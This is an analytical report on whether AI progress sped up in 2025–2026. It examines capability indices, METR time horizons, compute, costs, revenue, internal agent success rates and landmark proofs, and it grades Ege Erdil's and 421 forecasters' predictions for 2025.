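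The three studies use overlapping versions of the same index and mostly the same models, so they are not three independent confirmations. Still, the second tested alternatives that the first had not, and the third included another eight months of new models, over which the steeper line continued.

### A step, a steeper line or continuing acceleration

People use "acceleration" for at least three patterns, which have different consequences for later years. In the example below, the gain is 6 points in each of the first two years and 14 in the third.

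| Pattern | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-time step of 8 points | 6 | 6 | 14 | 6 | 6 |
| Steeper line | 6 | 6 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Continuing acceleration | 6 | 6 | 14 | 22 | 30 |

In every row, the third year's gain exceeds the first two combined, 14 points against 12, so you cannot tell from that year alone which pattern is under way. In the fourth year, the claim fails by a long way if the third year was a one-time step. It also fails on the steeper line, because the reference period now includes a fast year and totals 20. The claim holds again only if acceleration continues, 22 against 20, and even then it fails in the fifth year, 30 against 36. For the claim to hold every year, the gains would have to grow by more than 62% a year, which is the golden ratio again.

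A lasting change from 6 to 14 points a year can therefore make a claim like Baker's true about once. On the ECI, it was true for 12-month periods that began in the spring and summer of 2024. Someone who made the claim for each calendar year from 2025 onwards would have been wrong each time so far, even though progress remained faster than before the change.

Epoch AI's two lines combine the first two patterns, a step and a steeper slope. When the first reasoning models came out, the line for these models was 4.7 points above the other line, equal to about nine months of progress at the old pace. If both lines are extended to September 2026, they are 20 points apart, with roughly 5 points from the step and 15 from the steeper slope.

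There is little sign of the third pattern. The frontier rose 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5, and 14.9 from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Each rate is based on only two scores, so noise could hide a change of several points a year. The newest data are also consistent with a straight line. Epoch AI's September trend, extended to early December 2026, reaches 169, with a 90% range of 165 to 175 for the next record-setting model. The best model in the updated index scores 173, which is within that range, though the comparison is approximate because the scores were re-estimated.

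A steeper line can also reflect a temporary speed-up. *METR Time Horizons* describes a case in which the time horizon doubles every three and a half months for two years, then goes back to doubling every seven months. Horizons would remain about ten times as long as they would otherwise have been, a gain equal to two extra years of ordinary progress. During the two fast years, the record would look the same as it would under a permanent change. METR's November 2026 figure makes a short-lived boost less likely but cannot rule out a longer one.

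### Could both measures share one artefact?

The ECI and the time horizon both start rising faster in 2024, and people usually treat each as support for the other. Lewis suggested that a similar flaw in measurement might explain both changes. Reasoning models appeared in 2024, but so did many new benchmarks in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, all areas where these models do well. If the tests shifted towards reasoning at the same time as the models, the index would rise faster even if no single ability were improving faster.

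An index can start rising faster because its weights have changed, even if AI is improving no faster than before. Suppose, as a simplification, that AI improves by 18 points a year at reasoning and by 5 at everything else, and that neither rate changes. An index that gives reasoning 10% of the weight rises by 6.3 points a year. If new benchmarks increase that weight to 70%, the index rises by 14.1 points a year. These two rates are close to the slopes of Epoch AI's two lines.

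*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares benchmarks from before 2024 with later ones and finds that the later benchmarks' slopes are about 1.5 times as steep. Epoch AI's fitting method pulls all slopes towards zero to keep the estimates stable. Without that adjustment, the later slopes are about twice as steep.

Steeper slopes alone would not bend the trend, because the index gives a model fewer points for the same rise in score on a steep benchmark. The bend would have to come from the shift in what the tests measure. Steeper slopes would be expected if that shift had happened, but they could also have other causes. Most models in the index are fairly recent, and many score near the maximum on old benchmarks, which can make those benchmarks look less steep than they are.

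For the time horizon, Lewis points to the join between METR's sets of tasks. The shortest tasks are single steps, while the longer ones require many steps in a row, so a small improvement in reliability per step makes more difference on the longer ones. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time, it completes a 20-step task 36% of the time. Raising its reliability to 98% per step adds 3 points to its one-step score but raises its 20-step score to 67%. Steady improvement could therefore look slow on the short tasks and fast on the long ones. The share of METR's tasks that models solve does start rising faster once it reaches about 25%, which is near the join.

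Lewis offers two further clues. In METR's original paper, a fit that used only the longer tasks gave a steeper trend. And if Claude Opus 4.6's results are edited so that it passes all the short tasks it had failed, its time horizon falls by about 25%, even though a better record should not make a model look less capable. The drop occurs because a single curve has to cover two sets of tasks that separate models to different degrees. Without the short failures, the fitted curve becomes steeper and falls below 50% at a shorter task length.

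WeirdML's trend fits this explanation and Epoch AI's equally well, so it is not evidence for one over the other. WeirdML is a single benchmark with a gentle slope, its composition did not shift in 2024, and its trend did not bend. A real speed-up that was strongest in the skills companies trained for would also have left that trend unchanged.

Lewis calls the case far from conclusive, because the same data would appear if the benchmarks had become sharper and the index had corrected for that properly. The two explanations could both be partly true. o1 did far better than earlier models on the same hard mathematics problems, so a change in the mix of benchmarks cannot explain that gain. But how much the gain should count depends on the weight given to mathematics.

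The artefact therefore seems more likely to have exaggerated the speed-up than to have created it. But the agreement between the two measures is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent, because both moved from simpler tests to multi-step ones at about the same level of ability. Nguyen and Fithian's finding about tasks of 2 to 30 minutes is another reason for caution about 2024.

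The dispute matters little for Baker's prediction. If the index exaggerates progress from late 2024 onwards, it exaggerates all of 2025 but only part of the two years before. Correcting for this would make the 2025 gain an even smaller share of the earlier total. The dispute matters more for the claim that AI is now progressing at more than twice its former pace, because most of the evidence for that claim comes from these two measures.

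### Release dates and break dates

Companies choose when to release models, and this can change a trend without any change in research. Lewis gives an extreme case in which one company has the next top model and can release it all at once or in a hundred small upgrades over several months. The small upgrades would make a ranking of models shoot upwards, even though the final model is the same.

A line fitted to record-setting models has a milder version of this problem. Each record counts equally, so the fit gives more weight to periods with many releases. GPT-4 was the only model to set a record in 2023, while seven models did in 2025, so the estimate of the old pace depends on fewer models than the estimate of the new one.

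Epoch AI's April 2026 study prepared the data in four ways, and its main conclusions held in all of them. One version used only the main numbered releases from three companies. Another gave the frontier a value for every day by drawing straight lines between records, so that splitting one advance into several releases no longer made it look faster. But turning seven models' scores into 365 daily values adds no information, so a standard error calculated as if there were 365 separate observations would be far too small.

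An analyst who tries many break dates and keeps the best will often find one that looks significant even when the pace never changed. AIC and BIC count the break date as one extra parameter, which understates how much freedom the search provides. Epoch AI's factor of 5.7 is therefore probably somewhat too high.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* measured this risk with simulated data. With moderate noise, its method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. But when the simulated pace was constant, the method falsely reported a speed-up 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. Even if it never missed a real speed-up, a reported speed-up would multiply the odds of a real one by only about 2.6. The paper calls the method ad hoc and recommends it for flagging changes to investigate further. On the real data,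 the method found that the pace increased by a factor of 1.95 in April 2024, just under the paper's threshold of 2.

The date chosen for the break also affects the estimated size of the speed-up. When Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview, it fitted two lines to its own version of the index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of that assessment, reports that the later slope was between 1.86 and 4.28 times the earlier one, depending on which earlier model marked the break. Someone who chose the break after seeing the results could have reported either a near doubling or a fourfold speed-up. Globaia notes that METR's November 2026 assessment of faster progress inside Anthropic also uses the company's version of the index.

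It is safer to choose the break date for a reason that doesn't depend on the scores. The release of the first reasoning models on 12 September 2024 is a better candidate than 8 April, because an analyst could pick it without looking at the scores. The choice still involves some hindsight, since analysts forget events that were not followed by a rise.

### A checking procedure

Anyone who reads that AI progress has sped up can check the claim in the following order.

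1. Find out which period the old pace comes from, and keep it fixed. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* warns that if the baseline keeps absorbing new data, a steady acceleration raises the baseline as well, and a break may never appear.
2. Move the start of the year through all twelve months. If the claim holds for only some of them, look for the release that makes the difference.
3. Estimate the standard error from the scatter, the number of models and the length of the record. Treat a difference of less than two standard errors as undecided.
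4. Compare a straight line with a step, a steeper line and a curve, using scores that played no part in the fit. Use daily values as a check on release timing, but count models when calculating the error.
5. If the analyst searched for the break date, run the same search on simulated data with a constant pace and as many models. The share of false alarms shows how much the discovery is worth.
6. Recalculate the trend with benchmarks that existed before the supposed break, and look for a measure outside mathematics and programming.
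7. Wait for at least one more record, preferably from a different company, before calling the change lasting.

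## Checking the result against inputs, costs and real work

The ECI and the time horizon both depend on test scores, so they can share flaws that more testing would not reveal. Someone who doubts them can look instead at how much computing power companies use, what a given level of performance costs, how often AI finishes the work people give it, and how much customers pay for AI. These are all indirect measures of progress, and some can rise quickly while models hardly improve.

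### Computing power

According to Epoch AI, the AI computing capacity added worldwide each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Growth in new capacity therefore slowed at about the time the ECI began to rise faster. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between two generations of chips.

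The choice of scale matters here as much as for time horizons. If companies had added 100 units of capacity in 2023, growth of 2.5-fold a year would mean 250 units in 2024 and 625 in 2025, far more than the 350 added in the two earlier years combined. But the rate of additions went through only about 1.3 doublings in 2025, compared with 3.9 over 2023 and 2024. An investor could therefore truthfully say that the world added more AI computing power in 2025 than in the previous two years combined, even though 2025 was an ordinary year in a slowing trend.

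Other measures of computing power give different rates. Epoch AI found that the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that spending on computing grows fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. These rates can differ because a company can enlarge its biggest training run by taking chips from other work, without buying any. Each rate is an average over more than a year, so it cannot show whether 2025 was exceptional.

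### Getting more from the same compute

Researchers also find ways to train an equally good model with less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimated that this algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so a level of ability that takes 600 units of compute one year takes 100 the next. If compute grows fivefold and efficiency sixfold, the effect equals that of using 30 times as much compute with the old methods.

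Sam Altman's essay implied that ability rises with the logarithm of this combined figure for compute and efficiency. If so, the figure would have had to grow 900-fold in 2025 for that year's progress to match that of 2023 and 2024 together. With compute growing at its usual rate, efficiency would have had to improve 180-fold in one year.

The sixfold estimate is not independent evidence, because it comes from the same kind of combined benchmark scores as the ECI. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who can see data that outsiders have to infer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress had been the main driver of capability growth in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, and outsiders had usually overestimated the number.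 The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26. Anyone who judged progress by the size of training runs would have missed the Claude models that advanced the frontier.

Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers need compute to try out new algorithms, so the two inputs are hard to separate.

### Why faster inputs do not prove faster progress

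OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments per person than at any time since its records began in January 2025. It did not expect overall progress to speed up as much. As agents take over some tasks, the ones they cannot do take up more of the researchers' time and limit overall progress. If coding takes 40% of a project's time and becomes ten times as fast, the whole project still takes 64% as long, so the work goes about 1.6 times as fast.

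OpenAI has also compared inputs with results. Its agents' working time per researcher grew elevenfold between May and October 2026, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. Most of the period OpenAI measured came before the surge in agent use, and research takes months to reach a finished model, so a larger effect could still appear.

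Total compute figures also don't show how the compute is divided among models. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on Astra, its most capable model at the time, after early evidence of dangerous hacking ability. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Researchers moved most of it to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop, so an outsider who saw only the total would hardly have noticed the cut.

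### Pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a measure that does not depend on an answer key or the computing budget. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text after the first stage of its training. Researchers often express it as perplexity. A perplexity of 8 means the model's uncertainty is, on average, equivalent to a choice between eight equally likely continuations. Kaplan replied in December with Anthropic's figures.

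Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, although GPT-4.5, a larger model from early 2025, had a lower loss than either. The loss fell sharply between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, and an unreleased OpenAI model was better still. On this measure, 2026 brought more progress than 2024 and 2025 together, at least when starting from GPT-5.2, but the gain is smaller when starting from GPT-4.5.

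This is the best support that any input or training measure gives to a claim like Gavin Baker's, but for 2026 instead of 2025. However, models that split text into pieces differently get different scores, and OpenAI changed how it splits text after GPT-4. OpenAI also admits that it had little unseen text to test on. Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact, but Mowshowitz doubts that it is.

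The larger problem is that loss doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning. From GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, the ECI rose by almost 30 points while the loss barely changed, so OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from later training and longer thinking. In 2026 the loss improved a lot, but the ECI rose no faster than in 2025. A drop in loss is therefore a poor guide to how much more a finished model can do.

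### A falling price for the same score

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a doctoral-level science test fell much faster than that average, by more than 80-fold a year. It went from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months.

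Estimates vary this much because the price falls at different speeds for different tests and scores. An earlier Epoch AI estimate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the score chosen. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a study in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold on another. A single number for the fall in price depends on the test and score chosen, so anyone quoting one should name both.

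AI can become cheaper without becoming more capable. Suppose the best model scores 80% in January and no model does better by December, but the cost of an 80% score drops from $13 to $1. AI can also become more capable without becoming cheaper, if a company releases a model that scores 90% at $100 and the price of an 80% score does not change. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that models that run on a single consumer graphics card match the best models from a year earlier or less, which makes existing abilities available to many more people without adding new ones.

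Falling prices are good evidence for the version of Altman's Berlin prediction about usefulness, but weak evidence for the version about impressive progress.

Cost data can also address the objection that the time horizon rises because companies allow more spending on each task. Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, recalculated the trend with limits on what the AI could cost relative to a person. The doubling time stayed at around three months even under the strictest limit. Models may succeed mostly on the cheaper tasks of a given length, which would make them look more affordable than they are. Still, higher spending does not seem to explain the trend.

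### AI at work inside OpenAI and Google

The most direct check is whether AI completes the work people give it. In November 2026 the technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, compared benchmark time horizons with data from inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the models could handle tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on the ECI and METR's results were 41 times as long for Google (roughly six hours) and 33 times as long for OpenAI (roughly nine hours). Naam concluded that the well-known charts are wrong as descriptions of real work.

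OpenAI's figures come from its researchers' own use of coding agents. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would have needed. It left out tasks whose outcome was unclear. OpenAI updated the data in November. The last two rows of the table show a rough calculation that applies METR's formula to the success rates for two groups of tasks, using the geometric midpoint of each group's time range as the typical task length.

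| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% horizon for October agrees with Naam's figure, which Naam reached differently, by raising OpenAI's result to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. The 80% horizon grew by only about 30% in seven months, which fits Naam's finding that progress at this success rate was far slower than forecast. The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, a doubling time of five months, which is longer than METR's 3.6 months but not dramatically so. Both calculations rest on two points, and the 80% horizons are less reliable because they lie far outside the range of those points.

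Differences in definition widen the gap between Naam's figures and the benchmarks. An expert in a field can be up to ten times as fast as the programmers whose times METR uses. If OpenAI's estimates assume an expert, correcting for this could shrink its gap from 33-fold to about threefold, and Google's from 41-fold to about fourfold. The benchmark figures also rely partly on a conversion that treats five ECI points as one doubling of the time horizon, so an error of five points would halve or double the result.

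METR's set of tasks is also fixed, whereas OpenAI's researchers choose what to delegate. They may delegate harder work as the agents improve, which would make the success rate rise more slowly than ability. The rate would rise faster than ability if researchers learned to delegate only the kinds of work that agents do well. OpenAI found large differences between kinds of work, with agents succeeding on 79% of requests to monitor a training run but only 25% of requests to write code for running models. The company itself warned that a change in the choice of tasks may explain part of the improvement, according to Infobae.

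Success is also harder to define at work than in a test. In the September report, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, while the November figures cover tasks that agents completed on their own. An agent that needs one correction in an afternoon may be very useful and still count as a failure. But work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to fix, as TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* pointed out.

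People who use the models give mixed reports. In a small OpenAI survey, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather have the newest internal model than a mid-career engineer using a 2024 model. Some Google employees doubted that Gemini 4 Argon was as good as its benchmark results indicated, especially at programming, according to a Bloomberg story retold in iDNES.cz's *Gemini 4 míří k uživatelům. Uvnitř Googlu ale budí pochybnosti a rozpaky*.

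These data support METR's warning against reading its horizons as working days, but they don't show whether AI progressed more in 2025 than in the two years before it. OpenAI's series begins in January 2026 and Google has published only one period, so nobody can tell how large the gap between horizons and real work was in 2023 or 2024. If the gap was as large then as it is now, it does not change the number of doublings.

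### Revenue and adoption

Revenue is a useful check on whether AI has become more valuable, because customers have no reason to pay for a benchmark score. Epoch AI found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew more than ninefold over 2023 and 2024. For 2025 to beat those two years combined on a logarithmic scale, revenue would have had to grow by an even larger factor in that year alone.

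One company has since grown that fast, though over a later period. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026) reports that Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in a year, a twelvefold rise. But a company can also grow by taking customers from its competitors, so the test must use growth across the whole industry, which is likely to be lower.

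Revenue also lags behind progress. A model released in December earns almost nothing that year, because customers first have to test it, connect it to their own systems and find money for it in budgets they may have set months before. Falling prices make revenue even harder to interpret, because they can offset growth in use. If the price of a given result falls 13-fold and customers buy 13 times as much of it, revenue stays the same.

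Adoption is slower still. Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) show that about a quarter of American businesses use AI and that the share is rising gradually. Like a benchmark score, this share cannot exceed 100%. It also gives the same weight to a firm that drafts letters with an old chatbot and one that runs a hundred agents.

Even the people closest to the technology took time to adopt it. At the start of 2026 the median OpenAI researcher used coding agents only modestly. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's list prices, and by October $2,400. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reported that Claude takes part in more than 90% of AI research and development work at Anthropic but leads only 26% of it. A survey that measured only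 whether staff used AI would have shown almost everyone using it before most of the change happened.

### The proofs of 2026

The change was easy to see in mathematics. The mathematician Terence Tao had predicted that the hardest problems in FrontierMath would resist AI "for several years at least", according to *We are in a new paradigm of AI progress*. o3's score of 25% on the benchmark in December 2024 was a landmark. Less than two years later, GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the benchmark's hardest tier.

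By then AI was also solving problems that no person had solved. In early January 2026, it was still news when an AI agent solved, without human help, one of the many questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős (Mowshowitz's *AI #149*). In October OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, which took an average of about three hours of heavy computing each, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #189*. In November Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*.

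Measured by open problems solved, AI made more progress in 2026 than in all earlier years combined, by any reasonable count. AI could have done this without improving faster than before. Open problems are those that experts have tried and failed to solve, so an AI has to be about as good as the experts before it solves any. Imagine 100 problems with difficulties spread evenly between 165 and 175 on some scale, and an AI whose ability rises from 140 to 155 in one year and to 170 in the next. It solves none of them in the first year and about 50 in the second, although it improves by 15 points each year.

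Counting firsts is also open to hindsight bias. Nobody agreed in 2023 on how many Erdős problems equal one Riemann hypothesis, or on whether a proof counts if a mathematician worked on it with the AI. People forget the firsts they expected but did not get. Someone could cite contest results to show that 2025 was exceptional, or the famous conjectures still open that December to show that it was not. The number of solutions also depends on effort, since a company that tries 500 problems will solve more than one that tries five. A prediction like Tao's is better evidence than a list made afterwards, because Tao named the problems and the period before anyone knew the answer.

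Benchmarks can miss a jump of this kind. Most use questions with known answers so that they can be scored, which means they don't test whether AI can produce new mathematics. The ECI also averages mathematics with many other skills, so a jump in mathematics alone moves it much less. The proofs are therefore a good reason to suspect that the ECI understates AI's progress in mathematics in 2026, but they are not evidence about tasks such as booking a flight.

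### The indicators compared

The last two columns show whether the year brought more progress than the previous two years combined, the same test used for the ECI and the time horizon. Growth in quantities such as computing capacity, cost and revenue is measured in doublings.

| Indicator | What it measures | Delay | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New computing capacity | Chips available to train and run AI | Comes before the models, by months or more | No | No, on data to the middle of the year |
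| Algorithmic efficiency | Compute needed for a fixed level of ability | Months, until others test the models | Unknown; would have needed about 180-fold | Unknown; Kaplan considers it the main driver of recent gains |
| Pretraining loss at OpenAI | How well a model predicts text before later training | None inside the company | Unclear; depends on how much GPT-4.5 counts | Probably yes, if measured from GPT-5.2 |
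| Price of a fixed score | Cost of an ability that already exists | Weeks to months | No verdict on the frontier | No verdict on the frontier |
| Success on OpenAI's research tasks | Work that staff delegate to agents | Weeks to months | No data | Large gain, but no earlier years to compare |
| Revenue | What customers pay | Often a year or more | Unknown; would have needed more than ninefold | Fast enough at Anthropic, unknown for the industry |
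| Business adoption | Share of firms that use any AI | Years | No verdict | No sign of a jump |
| Landmark proofs | Results that nobody had achieved before | Almost none | Depends on which results count | Yes, in mathematics |

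## Grading forecasts made for 2025

Unlike most people who predicted a fast 2025, Ege Erdil gave reasons that could be checked afterwards. Writing for Epoch AI in February 2025, Erdil derived a claim about total progress from an estimate of computing power, and added numerical forecasts for benchmarks, revenue and particular tasks. Readers can therefore grade the overall claim, the specific forecasts and the reasoning separately.

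### Erdil's argument

Erdil attributed a common complaint, that progress since GPT-4 had been slower than expected, to the small growth in training compute. GPT-4 had used about ten times as much training compute as earlier models. Apart from xAI's Grok 3, no model since then had used much more than GPT-4, so companies had improved their models mainly through better algorithms and data. Erdil expected the next models to use about 3 × 10^26 operations each, more than ten times as many as GPT-4.

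To compare this jump with earlier progress, Erdil converted it into time. Suppose that better algorithms double the value of a unit of compute every five months. A tenfold increase in compute is then worth

log₂(10) × 5 ≈ 17 months

of algorithmic progress. Ten months of 2025 remained, which brought the total to 27 months. Only about 23 months had passed since GPT-4. The rest of 2025 would therefore bring more progress than the whole period since GPT-4.

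A doubling time of five months was at the fast end of the estimates for algorithmic progress, which made the argument more conservative. If efficiency doubled only every nine months, a tenfold increase in compute would be worth 30 months of algorithmic progress instead of 17. The size of the compute increase mattered more. To beat 23 months, compute had to contribute at least 13 months, which at Erdil's rate means a sixfold increase.

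### The claim on three scales

The best model when Erdil wrote the essay was o1, and Erdil still treats Claude 3.5 Sonnet as Anthropic's current model. Its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out on 24 February. Using Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead of o1 as the starting point does not change the ECI result, where it scored slightly below o1, but it does change the time-horizon result. The ECI scores below come from Epoch AI's September 2026 table. The time horizons are METR's original estimates, as collected by Epoch AI, and are 5.4 minutes for GPT-4, 39.2 for o1, 56.1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 288.9 for Claude Opus 4.5.

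| Scale | From GPT-4 to the starting model | From the starting model to the end of 2025 | Did the later period bring more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI points, from o1 | 16.5 | 12.4 | No |
| Doublings of the time horizon, from o1 | 2.9 | 2.9 | Level |
| Doublings of the time horizon, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 | 2.4 | No |
| Minutes of time horizon, from o1 | 34 | 250 | Yes |
| Minutes of time horizon, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 233 | Yes |

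The number of doublings is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between two horizons. From o1 to Claude Opus 4.5, for example, it is log₂(288.9 / 39.2), or 2.9. METR's revised estimates give the same results. There were 3.4 doublings in each period starting from o1. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, there were 4.1 before and 2.7 after.

A fair test of this claim has to count doublings, or something close to them, rather than minutes, because Erdil measured progress in months of algorithmic improvement and counted each doubling as the same five months. By that measure, progress in 2025 at best equaled that of the earlier years combined.

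The forecast did not clearly fail, however. The shortfall on the ECI is 4.1 points, and a difference in this kind of comparison must be about 7 points to be distinguishable from noise. The shortfall may have disappeared on the index's newer scores. Erdil's arithmetic allows a more precise test than the phrase "more than" does. If 23 months of progress raised the ECI by 16.5 points, 27 months of progress should have raised it by about 19, but the actual gain was 12.4.

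Erdil also made a weaker prediction, that the new models would bring a jump at least as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. That jump was 7.2 points in Epoch AI's earlier fit, so the prediction was correct as measured by the ECI.

### Whether the extra compute arrived

A forecast can come true for a reason its author didn't give. It can also fail because one input was wrong, even if the rest of the reasoning was sound, which seems to be roughly what happened here.

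Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train and GPT-5 about 6.6 × 10^25, a threefold increase and half of what the claim needed. xAI did achieve the needed increase, using about 5 × 10^26 operations for Grok 4, but the model scored 146.9 on the ECI, just below OpenAI's o3-pro, which was a month older. OpenAI had also trained a much larger model, GPT-4.5, which came out in February and scored below o1. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the AI Futures Project's review of a scenario its own staff had published, gives a best guess that no leading company went substantially beyond GPT-4.5 in a single training run that year, but stresses that this is very uncertain because companies reveal so little about training.

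Erdil's formula gives a different forecast with GPT-5's estimated compute. A threefold increase adds about 8 months, for a total of 18, or about 80% of the 23 months since GPT-4. The actual ratio on the ECI was 75%. This close match could easily be luck, because estimates for GPT-5 range from 2 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 operations, which gives anything from 10 to 26 months. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the figure for GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model at the end of the year. The formula also leaves out reasoning training and longer thinking, which contributed much of the year's gain. Still, the forecast seems to have gone wrong mainly because Erdil expected a compute increase that most leading models did not get.

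Erdil had foreseen part of the problem with Grok. He argued that Grok 3 was only somewhat better than rivals trained on a tenth of its compute because xAI's algorithms were less efficient, and he recommended comparing models from the same company. Grok 3 was far better than Grok 2, so he reasoned that OpenAI and Anthropic could expect a similar improvement when they scaled up. If they did not scale up as far in 2025, this prediction remained untested that year.

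### Benchmarks, revenue and tasks

Erdil's median forecast for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems, was 90% by the end of 2025. The best score was 80.9%, according to Epoch AI's later review of forecasts for the year. The forecast for FrontierMath was 75%, and the result was 40.7%. o3's announced scores were about 72% on SWE-bench Verified and 24% on FrontierMath. From those starting points, scores rose about half as much as predicted on SWE-bench Verified and about a third as much on FrontierMath.

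Both forecasts were higher than the share of problems that all of the year's models together could have solved. Epoch AI found that 87% of the SWE-bench problems it tested were within reach of at least one model. For FrontierMath, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* pooled more than a hundred runs of many models and estimated that even unlimited further attempts would leave the total below 70%. But Erdil was right about where FrontierMath scores were heading, though too early. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier in September 2026, so AI passed 75% within about nine months of the forecast date.

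The revenue forecast was much closer. Erdil expected OpenAI to take in about $12 billion in 2025. The investor Rob Toews (2025) reports in *Grading Our 2025 AI Predictions* that the company's annualised revenue (the latest month's revenue times twelve) rose from $6 billion to $20 billion during the year. That implies a total for the year of about $13 billion if revenue rose by the same amount each month, or just under $12 billion if it rose by the same percentage. But Erdil's figure matched OpenAI's own projection, so it is little evidence of independent foresight.

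Erdil listed three tasks that agents would do reliably and without help by the end of the year:

- book a restaurant table through a website;
- chart the rating of the strongest chess engine month by month since 2015;
- list the companies with recent filings that met certain limits on market value and cash.

The list is hard to grade because the word "reliably" has no success rate attached. On OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks, the best score rose from 24.5% to 72.6% during 2025. An agent that fails more than a quarter of simple tasks is not reliable in the ordinary sense, and Toews wrote in December that web agents were still not dependable enough for everyday use. The restaurant prediction therefore probably failed. The other two tasks are closer to programming, and agents may well have managed them.

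Erdil predicted that three other tasks would remain beyond AI's abilities: playing most new video games from start to finish, fixing a network fault on someone's computer by remote control, and replacing the music in a video with standard editing software. The prediction about games held. In January 2026 the forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, was still fairly sure that no AI could play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old without special help. Erdil gave only an example of each of the other two tasks, so whether those predictions held depends on which faults and edits one tries.

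Erdil also thought AI would still be unable to write a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run) for a language as complex as Rust. This forecast was also correct, but only narrowly. By February 2026, AI agents had written a compiler for C, a simpler language, from very precise specifications.

### What 421 forecasters expected

One person's forecast can miss through bad luck. At the end of 2024, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked its readers and followers to predict the same eleven outcomes for the end of 2025. 421 people took part. According to Epoch AI's review, most were early in their careers and had high expectations for AI. Nearly three quarters reported some experience in the field, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

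| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | Share of 80% intervals that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench, hacking-contest problems | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
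| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

On RE-Bench, a score of 0 means no improvement on the code supplied, and 1 means matching a strong human solution. The last column shows how well forecasters judged their own uncertainty. Some gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result, so about 80% of these ranges should have contained it. The ranges were slightly too wide on three benchmarks and far too narrow on revenue.

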